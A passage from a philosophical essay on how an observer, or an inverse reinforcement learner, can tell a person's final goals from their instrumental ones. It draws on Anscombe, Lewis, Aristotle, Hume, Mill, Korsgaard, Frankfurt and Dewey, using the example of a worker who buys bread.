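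Recent papers make narrower assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains mistakes by imperfect memory, so a worker who keeps her money may have forgotten she has it. The paper assumes that the agent and the observer both know how the environment works, and it acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent is still learning and gets better at obtaining reward. If the worker became more reliable at getting bread, this assumption would rule out the explanation that she hates it. The paper acknowledges that exact rewards cannot be recovered, and one of its aims is to find a reward function with the same best policy. By that standard, bread and payday are equally good answers to what the worker wants.

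These assumptions can also be wrong without the observer noticing. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of how people plan will be completely accurate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

### Learning how people plan from known rewards

Researchers could instead learn how people plan by studying people whose rewards they already know. Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict policies from known rewards, then used it to infer rewards from new behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. They proved that, under standard assumptions and with unlimited data, no method could do better on the same kind of behaviour. Their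 network scored close to the maximum on a test Shah and colleagues designed, and also worked on simulated robot tasks with poor demonstrations.

The method needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and someone to supply the correct rewards. In a simulation, the researchers know the rewards because they chose them, but a person's rewards are harder to know. Suppose researchers pay a volunteer £5 to steer a robot to a target, and label reaching the target as her reward. She may care only about the £5, or about what she will buy with it. The network would still learn to treat reaching the target as her final goal, because that is how the researchers labelled it.

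### Evidence about how the agent thinks

The observer could also require a planner to describe how the worker actually thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility with a poker example. A player has a hand that only four tens could beat, and she calls when her opponent bets very confidently. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be in love with him, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to let him win. Both explanations fit her call, but her reasoning is different in each.

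Someone who could inspect those steps might be able to tell whether she wanted the money or the man, but they would first have to know which steps were about the cards and which were about his behaviour. The parts of a brain aren't labelled in the way that programmers often label the parts of a program.

Similarly, if the worker pictures the bakery while deciding whether to go to work, the greedy pair is wrong about how she thinks, even though it predicts everything she does. So the force of Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on what counts as a planner. Behaviour can never rule out the greedy pair if a planner is any function that produces the right behaviour, but psychology and neuroscience could rule out the pair if a planner has to describe a process in the worker's head. Even then, evidence that she looks ahead to the bakery wouldn't show that she wants bread for its own sake,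 since she might also be looking ahead to dinner.

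## Whether shared ways of explaining action fix the final goal

Hardly anyone who saw the worker buy a loaf would suspect that she hates bread. Perhaps the normative assumptions people share, rather than those of any one learner, decide which goals are final. On this view, a chain of purposes ends where people stop asking what something is for.

### Where the questions stop

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, made the question "Why?" the mark of intentional action. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to supply a house with water, and supplies the water to poison the government members inside. Each answer to "Why?" describes his action in a wider context. He has to be able to give the answers himself, and they have to make sense as ways of getting things done. Someone who says he is going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the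 basement hasn't explained why he is going upstairs.

The series can't end with just any answer. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* gives the example of a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow, because any farm like his could do with one. We may not know why his farm could do with one, but it would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with. Anscombe calls this kind of answer a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what the agent sees as good about the thing he wants. "It's pleasant" and "it's healthy" are others, and she doesn't think they all reduce to one. The agent can be wrong about whether the thing is pleasant or healthy, but what he sees in it must "really be one of the many forms of good" (Anscombe, quoted in Bond's 1981 *On Desiring the Desirable*).

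Anscombe then imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. A patient listener would look for something that made the mud desirable to him, such as its feel or what it stood for. But if he rejects every suggestion and says he has nothing to explain, since anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe calls this "fair nonsense", as Platts reports in *The Object of Desire*.

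The man claims that mud is his final goal, and he isn't hiding a further purpose. The listener can't understand the claim because the man won't say what he sees in mud. A reward function doesn't require such an explanation, so a learner can assign a reward of 10 to mud as easily as to bread.

Defenders of shared explanation can answer the sceptic who says that bread might always serve a further end. If the worker says she enjoys fresh bread, someone who asks what she wants enjoyment for hasn't found a gap in her explanation. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, calls such answers conversation stoppers, and says that a person who doesn't see why they stop the conversation isn't competent in our practice of trading explanations. We also learn what "for its own sake" means from conversations like these. If the phrase means only that the "what for?" questions have run out, a learner's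 ability to build a larger model gives us no reason to doubt that the worker's goal is final.

This view also gives a reason not to treat Alice's vegetables as a means to enjoyment. Millgram thinks it is a mistake to take fun for an objective. In his example, a man queues for a roller coaster ticket because riding roller coasters is fun. Having fun is the point of the ride, not a further thing he does by means of it. You can keep asking what is fun about it (it's thrilling) and what kind of thrill it is, perhaps without end, but none of the answers turns the ride into a means. So the chain of purposes can already have ended even if the questions continue indefinitely.

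### Answers that stop the questions too early

An explanation that satisfies the listener may not state the agent's final goal. Gosling imagines a man who loves food and has become convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable. He asks for a nut cutlet, and when someone asks why, he says that it is healthy. Most people would stop there and take him for a hypochondriac. But if they asked why he wants healthy food, he could reasonably answer that it is pleasant.

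Gosling considers the reply that only the agent's own last answer counts. If so, we can no longer find the end of the series by noticing when a further question sounds absurd, because "what do you want healthy food for?" sounded absurd and still had an answer. The listener knows only that he has heard enough to make sense of the action. Pleasure is the man's final goal because of how he actually reasoned, not because of anything in the conversation.

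In other cases, the agent has no further answer but hasn't reached anything he sees as good. A tourist looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast is taken aback when someone asks him what breakfast is for. He can say that it keeps him going through the morning, but he had never thought of that and it isn't why he set out. Breakfast is just something he always has. Gosling points out that if "it's breakfast" counts as a desirability characterisation, it will be hard to exclude lunch and tea. Questions may also stop at the worker's bread because buying bread is so ordinary that nobody thinks to ask about it.

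Where the questions stop also depends on what the questioner wants to know. In Gosling's example, a beginner at chess moves his knight. If we want to know his purpose, "to threaten the queen" may be enough. A teacher wants to know how the threat fits into a strategy. Someone who has noticed that the beginner moves his knight whenever he can may want to know what attracts him to it. The answer may be that he thinks of the pieces as knights in armour and loves the leap over the castle. All three could ask "what do you want to move the knight for?", just as a bank guard and a biographer could ask the same question about Kautz's bank robber.

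Idle actions don't fit the pattern. Anscombe allows people to answer "no particular reason", and compares this to answering "none" when asked how much money is in your pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, doubts the comparison because "none" is an amount of money, whereas "no reason" isn't a reason but a rejection of the questioner's assumption that there was one. O'Brien mentions a woman who idly but intentionally drums her fingers and sees little appeal in doing so. A learner that explains everything by rewards has to give the drumming a reward of its own or treat it as noise, whereas ordinary explanation allows for actions that are neither mistakes nor the pursuit of anything.

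What counts as a good answer can change too. Platts imagines an outsider who joins in another culture's rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. He eventually wants to do it too, though he still can't say what is good about it. Platts thinks the outsider has begun to understand these people, and that many of us are in the same position with our own desires, like the lonely husband who kisses a photograph of his wife before going to sleep. He adds that trying to understand others may lead us to recognise goods we had overlooked, or to find that some we had accepted were only imagined. I think this is true, and it is a problem for the view that the present stopping points are correct by definition.

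### Making the best sense of Karl

Another version of the view relies on people's shared principles for making sense of one another, rather than on conversations. According to interpretivists, a person's beliefs and desires are, roughly, the ones that make the best sense of what she does. Chalmers's *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* traces this approach through Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis.

One shared way of explaining action is the principle of charity. Davidson wanted a theory of a person that finds him, by our own standards, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis quotes this but allows for the life history of the person, whom he calls Karl. An interpreter shouldn't attribute our beliefs to Karl if his life has given him no reason to share them, and should attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place.

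Applied to desires, Lewis's improved principle directly limits which final goals we can attribute to Karl. It requires a common system of "basic intrinsic values" that would give us roughly the desires we have, given our beliefs, and would give Karl roughly his, given his own. So if Karl wants something that we don't, we should first suppose that he has different beliefs about what it leads to. The match is only rough because training also affects what people like for its own sake, as in Lewis's example of learning to like raw eel.

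A second principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, though he needn't be perfectly rational. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, collects passages in which Lewis says that, according to common sense, people are only modestly rational. Even modest rationality counts against the interpretation that the worker hates bread but skilfully makes sure that she gets it.

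Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, asks how much we could work out from the second principle alone. He represents a person's beliefs by a function C, which gives each possible world a probability, and her basic values by a function V, which gives each world a number for how desirable it is. C and V fit her if, whatever evidence she receives, her action then has at least as high an expected desirability as any alternative.

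We can group together all the worlds in which the worker experiences and does exactly the same things throughout her life. Fit depends only on the group's total probability and average desirability, so C and V can vary within the group as long as these two numbers stay the same. For example, a group might contain one world in which her friends enjoy her dinners and another in which they only pretend to and she never finds out.

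| Interpretation | Friends enjoy it | Friends pretend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants them to enjoy it | probability 0.9, desirability 10 | probability 0.1, desirability 0 | 9 |
| The two worlds swapped | probability 0.1, desirability 0 | probability 0.9, desirability 10 | 9 |
| She cares only about her own life | probability 0.9, desirability 9 | probability 0.1, desirability 9 | 9 |

In the second row, she is fairly sure that her friends are pretending, and she prefers it that way. If the interpreter makes the same kind of change in every group, this row fits everything she would ever do as well as the first row does. Lewis concludes that fit with behaviour alone would leave people's beliefs and desires radically indeterminate.

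He therefore also needs charity, to which he adds a preference for natural contents over gerrymandered ones. An interpreter should presume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. This presumption can be overturned. He compares the case to "quadding", which is like adding except that the answer is always 5 once the numbers are large enough. You could intend to quadd, but only if you said or thought something that made adding a bad fit. Otherwise, an interpreter should take you to intend adding.

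Mud isn't gerrymandered, so the preference for natural contents doesn't exclude Anscombe's example. The rest of charity does, because it requires us to interpret people as having desires that we would find reasonable in someone with their history. If a man carries home a saucer of mud, we should suppose that he likes the feel of it or plans to pot a plant before we suppose that he wants mud for no reason. But Lewis still allows him to have that desire if every reasonable interpretation fits his behaviour badly.

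Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo give a mathematical version, in which an observer describes a system as believing that it is in some environment and trying to bring about some event there. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is bound to succeed whatever it does. Most systems have many such descriptions. They regard this as a strength, because they think an observer chooses to take the stance and can also choose how to apply it.

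Suppose the worker would stop buying bread if her friends left town. An observer who takes the intentional stance should then say that she wants the bread for the dinner, even if her friends never leave, because that description better predicts what she would do. But if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible circumstance, the stance gives him no reason to prefer either.

### Evidence about goals, or what makes them true

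If people agree that explanations of shopping usually end at bread, we should ask whether their agreement is evidence for that claim or what makes it true. Agreement that a red sky at night means good weather tomorrow is evidence about the weather, and it could be mistaken. But a red traffic light means stop because people agree that it does.

People's agreement about why a worker buys bread could easily be good evidence of the worker's goal, since they have bought bread themselves and talked to others who do. But they could still all be wrong about the worker, just as the people who rated the aliens in Baker and colleagues' study could agree with one another and be wrong about where an alien was going.

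The claim that shared explanation makes goals final is much stronger. Lewis, an interpretivist, thinks that having a desire just consists in being assigned it by the interpretation that best fits the shared principles, given all the physical facts about the person. Karl's neighbours can be wrong about what he wants, because they may know too little about him or misapply the principles, but the principles themselves can't turn out to be false. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* explicitly rejects the idea that charity is a discovery about human psychology or a bold guess that we make about each other.

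*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) turns Lewis's point about fit into a puzzle that tests this stronger claim. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. The natural explanation is that he believes he is in a normal world and wants to be rich there. Another explanation is that he believes things behave normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, with a quite different world outside, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. On this explanation, he hardly considers the possibility that the world is normal and doesn't care what happens if it is.

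Both explanations make sense of Karl's hitting the seesaw, and Williams argues that both kinds of explanation can be extended to everything Karl is disposed to do. If an interpretation is correct because it makes sense of Karl's choices given his evidence, then nothing makes it true that he wants riches in the ordinary world. This indeterminacy is much worse than the tolerable kind, where it is unclear exactly what someone wants. The formal argument depends on a particular theory of rational choice. Without changes, it fails under the theory Lewis held, but Williams proposes ways to repair it.

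Lewis's charity can exclude the bubble, because nobody with Karl's history would have reason to believe in it. It is less clear how charity applies to the last row of the table, where the worker cares only about her own experiences and actions. She isn't perverse, and she has the same beliefs as the worker in the first row. They differ only in whether their friends' enjoyment matters to them for its own sake or only because it affects their own lives. An interpreter who thinks that people care about their friends will choose the first row. A philosophical egoist, who thinks that people ultimately care only about themselves, will choose the last and think he is being just as charitable. Charity requires interpreters to rely on their own view of what people want for its own sake, so it can't settle a dispute between interpreters who disagree about that.

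The principle of charity also does little to settle whether the worker's final goal is enjoying bread or eating with friends. Both are reasonable final goals and neither is gerrymandered, so the presumption that excludes mud gives little reason to prefer one. If anything in Lewis's account settles which goal is final, it is the physical facts, including how the worker would act if her friends left town and what is going on in her brain.

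### Do people stop in the same place?

Shared ways of explaining action can determine which goals are final only if people do explain actions in similar ways. Psychologists have studied the levels at which people explain what they do, though usually to answer other questions.

Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner study how people identify their own actions. Their questionnaire lists 25 activities, each with a lower-level description of how one does it and a higher-level description of why. Making a list, for example, can be "writing things down" or "getting organized". Some people consistently prefer the higher level and others the lower, but circumstances also affect which description people choose. In an experiment that Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues published in 1984, people drank coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, awkward one. Those with the awkward cup were more likely to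 describe what they were doing as lifting a cup or swallowing, and less likely to describe it as getting energised.

The level at which someone naturally describes an action depends on the person and on how hard the action is. But people who choose "writing things down" as the description would presumably agree that they were doing it to get organised. The results show which level of description people attend to, and people who differ in this could still all give the same final goal if someone kept asking them why.

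Market researchers use laddering interviews to find out why people buy things, and the interviewer keeps asking why after each answer. In a well-known example from a 1988 guide by Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman, a woman says that she prefers flavoured crisps and explains why in five steps: they have a strong taste, so she eats fewer of them, so she doesn't get fat, so she has a better figure, which gives her self-esteem. If someone had asked her in a shop, she would probably have stopped at the taste.

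Laddering may be weaker evidence than it seems that people can trace their explanations up to something they want for its own sake. The method assumes that products have attributes, that attributes have consequences, and that consequences matter because of a person's values, so a good interview is one that reaches a value. Interviewers also have techniques for people who get stuck, such as asking what they would do without the product. An interviewer could lead Gosling's tourist from breakfast to self-esteem in this way, and every answer might be sincere, but none of this would have been in his mind when he was looking for a restaurant.

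The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to list final goals directly. In his survey, people rank 18 terminal values, such as freedom and wisdom, and separately rank 18 instrumental values, such as being honest or ambitious. Heath and Fogel (1978) found that people didn't reliably divide the values as Rokeach had. Shalom Schwartz (1992) surveyed people in 20 countries on 56 values, phrasing the terminal ones as nouns and the instrumental ones as adjectives. He found that the distinction made little difference to which values people tended to rate as important together. For example, "an exciting life" is on the terminal list and "daring" is on the instrumental one, but both belong to a group he calls stimulation.

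These results count against a shared list of final goals, but they are weaker evidence against a shared way of explaining action. Schwartz measured how important people's values were to them, and someone might rate excitement and daring alike while knowing that she is daring for the sake of excitement. Honesty can be both final and instrumental, so it would be impossible to sort correctly into one list or the other. Anscombe's account doesn't need a list, and Millgram says that trying to make one would be as confused as trying to list all the premises that could appear in valid arguments.

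The account does require that people who hear the same full story about an action mostly agree on what its final goal is. None of these studies tests that, and Gosling's examples suggest that people would agree more readily about the farmer and his cow than about breakfast.

### A prior that everyone shares

One objection is that a prior is still an assumption even when everyone shares it. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, watching the worker doesn't help observers choose between them, no matter how many observers start with the same prior.

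There is also reason to expect a shared prior to be wrong about final goals in particular. People mostly explain each other's actions to cooperate, predict and assign blame, and they can usually stop once they know enough for that. The baker only needs to know that the worker will come back for bread tomorrow, so a habit of ending explanations at bread could spread among bakers whether or not bread is anyone's final goal.

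Interpretivists can reply that a prior is open to criticism only if there is a fact it could be wrong about. A forecaster's prior about rain can be bad because whether it rains doesn't depend on what he expects. Suppose we knew everything the worker would do in any circumstances and everything that goes through her mind, and the best explanation by ordinary standards was that she wants bread for its own sake. Someone who said she might still want something further would have to explain what wanting it would amount to. He couldn't appeal to what she really wants in some other sense, because our only concept of wanting is the one we use to explain people.

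Elliott describes an analogy of Lewis's that makes this reply more attractive. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures, but temperatures don't contain numbers, and it makes no sense to ask whether the true temperature is 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Lewis thought we use the contents of beliefs and desires similarly, to keep track of mental states by what they cause. Perhaps, then, there is no fact about whether the worker is rewarded for each day with bread or penalised for each day without it.

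The reply works for differences that nothing in her life or mind would ever reveal, but most disputes about final goals are about differences that could be revealed. If the worker lost interest in bread when her friends left town, the baker would say that he had been wrong to stop asking at bread, and that she had wanted it for the dinners. Ordinary people accept that they can be wrong about where to stop asking, so a view that takes its standard from ordinary practice has to accept this too.

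An interpreter can also defend charity no matter what the agent does. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a case in which Lewis's two principles add nothing, because anything Karl does would confirm them. If an interpreter can always find some reasonable desire to explain what Karl is doing, finding one tells us very little about Karl.

Suppose the man with the saucer of mud goes to great trouble to get mud when nobody is watching, gives up things he enjoys for it, does nothing with it, and sincerely denies that he likes the feel of it or that it stands for anything. Lewis's interpreter should eventually conclude that he wants mud for its own sake, because every more reasonable interpretation fits the evidence badly. Anscombe's listener still can't see what is good about it, and may doubt that "wanting" is the right word. They share the same evidence and everyday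 concepts but disagree about whether a final goal has to make sense to anyone else.

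## What philosophers have taken to make an end final

The man with the saucer may want mud for its own sake even if no one else sees the point. On the view that facts about the agent decide which goals are final, whether mud is an end or a means for him depends on facts about him, such as how his desires depend on one another. An observer may not be able to tell which it is.

Speaks (2004) points out in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that physicists learn about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. Anyone who thinks the worker's final goal is just as independent of her purchases has to say what kind of fact that goal is.

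### Why a chain of reasons has to end

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because our desire would then be "empty and vain". People make bridles for the sake of riding, and soldiers ride for the sake of victory, but such a chain must end somewhere. A means gets its appeal from what it leads to. If a worker wanted money only for bread, bread only for dinner, and so on without end, nothing would make any of them appealing.

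Aristotle is also looking for a single chief good, for the sake of which we want everything else. Anscombe objected that a stopping point for each chain doesn't give us one stopping point for all of them. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, sets out the alleged mistake, which amounts to a step from claim 1 to claim 2:

1. Every chain of purposes ends in something.
2. There is something in which every chain of purposes ends.

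Green points out that every father has a child, but no one child belongs to every father. Likewise, the worker might shop for the sake of bread, write letters for the sake of friendship and spend her evenings on music for its own sake, with no single end that all three serve. A reward function can represent such a person, since it can reward three things as easily as one.

Green thinks that Aristotle doesn't make this mistake, because his claim in the passage is only conditional. If there is an end that we want for its own sake and for which we want everything else, and if we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, then that end is the chief good. Aristotle argues later that happiness meets these conditions. We choose wealth and flutes only for what they lead to. We choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, and we choose happiness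 only for itself. If Green is right, the case for a single final end depends heavily on this claim about happiness. We need only Claim 1 to say that the worker has final goals.

A chain of ends might instead form a circle. The worker might eat bread to have the strength to work, work to earn money, and want money for bread. Green discusses an argument by Peter Vranas that Aristotle hasn't excluded such circles, and replies that a circle, like an infinite chain, would leave action with nothing to aim at. The reward model supports Green, at least for someone who discounts. Suppose nothing in the circle has a reward, each of its three steps takes a day, and the worker discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. Then the value of having money must equal 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 times itself. Only 0 equals 0.729 times itself, so nothing in the circle would be worth anything to her, and she would have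 no reason to pursue any of it. Without discounting, she could consistently believe that money was worth 10 because it led back to money, which was worth 10, but she would never receive any of that reward.

Hume makes a similar argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume doesn't think he is missing one. The man might also say he needs his health to do his job, which he does for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

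The man's two series of answers diverge at health. An observer who heard only the series about his job might expect him to stop exercising once he gave up work, and would be wrong if he also hated being ill.

Hume argues that reason alone can't give us our ultimate ends. He says that something must be desirable simply because it agrees immediately with human sentiment. When a person gives his last answer to why he wants something, Hume thinks he is only reporting how he feels, and that he feels that way because of human nature. Anscombe thinks the last answer should be a desirability characterisation, which shows what the person sees as good about the thing.

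Neither argument helps an observer tell which link is last. Hume's man says he wants money for pleasure, but people can be wrong about themselves. Speaks uses self-deception as an example of acting intentionally without knowing why. So philosophers have looked for tests that don't rely only on what the man says.

### Testing money and bread

The counterfactual test is whether someone would still want a thing if it led to nothing else. Aristotle uses it when he says that we would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even "if nothing resulted from them". Most people would not want money that could never buy anything, so for them money is a means. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, recommends such thought experiments because people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together. Someone may value biodiversity for itself, or because it keeps ecosystems stable and gives scientists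 more to study. To find out, she can imagine a rare species of rodent whose extinction would affect nothing else, and ask whether she would mind.

As it stands, the test gets superstitions wrong. Suppose a woman touches wood for luck. This leads to nothing, but she wants to do it, so the test counts touching wood as one of her final goals. The test must also require that she knows it leads to nothing.

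The test can't give an answer about bread until someone decides where having the bread stops and its results begin. Hardly anyone would want a loaf they could never eat, so if eating is a result of having bread, hardly anyone wants bread for its own sake. That may be the right answer, and "bread" in the worker's reward function may have been shorthand for eating it. But someone could then ask us to remove the taste and the feeling of being full as well. Millgram's point about roller coasters applies here too, since enjoying the taste may be what eating the bread consists in rather than a result of it.

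The dependence test checks whether a desire depends on a belief about results. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know that it is gone. Hume states the general principle that if we were totally indifferent to an end, we would be just as indifferent to the means. The worker's desire for money depends on her belief that it will buy bread, so she should lose interest in money if she learns that the bakery has closed for good and believes that nothing else she wants is for sale.

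This test can also detect goals that are both final and instrumental. Imagine that the worker has money and expects to share a dinner after she buys bread. She then learns that there will be no more dinners. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, as before, the three possibilities come out like this:

| What she wants for its own sake | Reward for bread | Reward for dinner | Buys bread while expecting dinner | Buys bread after learning there is none |
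|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 10 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Bread and dinner | 5 | 5.56 | 73% | 62% |
| Dinner | 0 | 11.11 | 73% | 50% |

In the middle row, losing the dinner halves the value of bread, so her desire for bread depended only partly on her belief about the dinner.

Timothy Schroeder proposed a more scientific test in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Desires move us to act, make us pleased or disappointed, and affect what we learn from experience. Schroeder takes the last of these to be what a desire essentially is. Roughly, to want something for its own sake is for the brain's learning system to treat it as a reward. If the worker's brain treats eating bread as a reward and money only as a sign that bread is coming, bread is final and money is not.

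Running this test would be harder than it sounds. According to a widely held theory, certain brain cells signal how much better or worse things have gone than the animal expected. In the reward model, this prediction error is:

prediction error = reward + 0.9 × value of the new state − value of the old state

On a day when the worker finds the bakery closed and keeps her money, the error is 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 if bread is her final goal, and −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 if payday is. Potential shaping never changes this error, because its effects on the rewards and the values cancel out. So even scientists who recorded the error signal perfectly couldn't tell whether she wanted bread or payday. They would need to record the reward before her brain combined it with what she expected.

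Philosophers also disagree about which part of the system matters. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an addict's brain over-predicts how rewarding the drug will be. They attribute this to a fault in the expected reward, and conclude that addictive behaviour doesn't come from what the addict wants for its own sake. One reply is that desires must be states of the expected reward after all. But the worker expects reward whenever she has money, so if this reply is right, the theory seems to need another way to tell her means from her ends.

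A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic objection. Schroeder's argument works only if "reward" means the same thing in learning theory as in ordinary speech. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, and it changes what she does later only because she consciously expects more of the same. If the two senses differ, a theory of learning could be correct and still not explain what it is to want something. The learning system would then be, at best, good evidence about a person's final goals.

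### Mill's miser

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the hedonist John Stuart Mill says that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because its worth lies entirely in the things it buys. But some people come to want money so much that they would rather have it than spend it, and this desire may grow as their desires for other things fade. Mill says that money, once only a means to their happiness, has then become part of what they mean by happiness.

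The answer to the counterfactual test depends on how we remove the results. A miser won't mind being told that he can never spend his money. But he will be distraught if the government withdraws his banknotes and no shop will take them. He wanted to be rich, and paper that nobody accepts doesn't make him rich, so his distress doesn't show that he wanted money for the sake of buying things. Something is money partly because it can buy things, so taking away that power changes the thing itself as well as its results.

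The dependence test does better here. When the miser was young, his desire for money depended on beliefs about what it would buy, and now it doesn't. The test concerns what a desire depends on now, so its origin doesn't matter. Mill mentions evidence an observer could look for, which is that the miser still wants money after he has stopped wanting the things it could buy. But this evidence is good only if the observer knows what the miser expects. If he is secretly terrified of ending up poor, his desire still depends on a belief that money will keep him from poverty.

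The miser's case is also a problem for most of the learning methods described so far, because they assume that one reward function fits all of the behaviour. A learner with records of his whole life would have to fit the same rewards to the young man who saved up for things and the old man who saved for its own sake. It might infer that he had always liked money a little, which was never true.

### Coats, frying pans and hunger

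Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), separates the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness from the contrast between ends and means, which people often treat as the same. Something can therefore be an end even if it owes its goodness to circumstances outside it. She writes about what is good, but the same point applies to what people want.

Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. It keeps out the cold, but the people who want one won't swap it for a warmer plastic parka. They want the coat partly for its own sake, but only on the condition that it is useful. She says the same of handsome china and beautifully enamelled frying pans.

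The counterfactual test and the dependence test can both wrongly suggest that a woman wants a mink coat merely as a means to warmth. She might not want the coat in a country where it is never cold. Her desire also depends on her belief that the coat will keep her warm, so she might stop wanting it if she found out that it let in the wind. But her refusal of the parka shows that she wants the coat for more than warmth, even though warmth is a condition of her wanting it.

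The refusal suggests another test: offering a substitute that serves the further purpose at least as well. Someone who wants a thing only for that purpose should accept it. This test has limits too. The woman might want the mink to look elegant, and a parka won't help her with that. A perfect imitation might, so her answer to that offer would tell us more. People who want a dress because Princess Diana wore it would refuse even an exact copy.

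A learner can represent conditions like these if its designer thought of them. Suppose it gives the woman points for being warm and points for owning a mink coat, and adds them up. The coat must earn points of its own to explain her choice in the cold, but none to explain her choice in the hot country. Unless the learner has a separate feature for owning a mink coat where she can use it, it will probably treat some of her choices as mistakes. Similarly, the worker may want bread only when she is hungry without wanting it only in order to stop being hungry.

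### Putting and playing golf

J. L. Ackrill, in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974), tries to explain how Aristotle can say that we choose pleasure and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness. He compares them to putting, which a golfer does for the sake of playing golf. Putting is part of the game, unlike buying a club, which a golfer does so that he can play later. In the same way, pleasure and virtue could be parts of a happy life.

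*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* applies this idea to theories on which a rational person always aims to get as much happiness or satisfaction as possible. The chapter argues that utility theory commits its supporters to treating everything else she wants as only a means to that, even though some of her ends could be parts of her happiness, and these could be final in their own right.

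The reward model has the same difficulty with parts. A golfer could receive a reward of 1 for each of 18 holes, or a single reward of 18 when he finishes the round. Without discounting, a full round earns him 18 either way, so if he is sure to finish, he behaves the same way in both cases. But in the second case, each putt looks like a means to having finished a round.

An observer could offer him nine holes on a day when the course closes early. He gets a reward of 9 if each hole is rewarded separately, and nothing if only a full round counts. If he plays, that is some evidence that the holes matter to him individually. It isn't conclusive, because he would also play under a third version, in which he is rewarded on leaving for however many holes he has played.

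Offering a golfer a shortcut is a better test of whether putting is just a means for him. He would be delighted to be given a set of clubs, because he wouldn't have to buy them, but he probably wouldn't be delighted if someone offered to do all his putting for him. Free bread was also a shortcut, because it let the worker skip earning the money.

### A use for final ends

Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (first published in 1992), describes a familiar view on which the value of a means is wholly instrumental, because it comes from some desirable end outside it. If that end is itself a means to something else, it is only intermediate. Frankfurt thinks this view leaves out the usefulness of having final ends. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have nothing worth doing and would be bored, so we need final ends partly for the activity they give us.

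A woman with empty evenings might take up baking to fill them. If filling the time were all she cared about, baking wouldn't work very well, because she would have no reason to mind whether the loaf rose. She has to come to care about making good bread. That goal is still final, even though she has a reason for having it, which is that it makes her evenings better. A chain of purposes can therefore end in a goal that she had good reason to adopt.

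An observer applying the dependence test has to ask separately what supports the baker's wish for a good loaf and what supports her wish to keep having such wishes. While she is kneading the dough, her wish for a good loaf doesn't rest on any belief about her evenings, which she may not even be thinking about. If she discovered that baking had stopped improving her evenings, she might eventually give it up, but that wouldn't show that bread had only ever been a means to a pleasant evening.

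She also can't simply decide to care about bread, though she can buy flour and see whether she gets interested. Frankfurt later argued that love gives us our final ends, and that we don't have direct voluntary control over what we love.

### Dewey's objection

John Dewey denies that our purposes lead up to a fixed final end. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he describes what we aim at as an "end-in-view", a plan for dealing with some present difficulty. It guides what we do now, much as a hypothesis guides an experiment. As we look for ways to achieve it, we learn what it would require and what else it would bring about, and we revise the end as well as the means. Once we achieve it, it becomes one of the conditions we work with next. Dewey therefore thinks that means and ends form a continuous series, and that whether a particular stage is a "means"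 or an "end" depends on how we look at it.

Dewey illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic essay about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want more. He finds these people absurd because they value the pork without regard to what it takes to get it. A sensible person decides how much she wants roast pork partly by finding out how she could roast it.

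Aristotle remarks that the same person often identifies happiness with health when ill and with wealth when poor.

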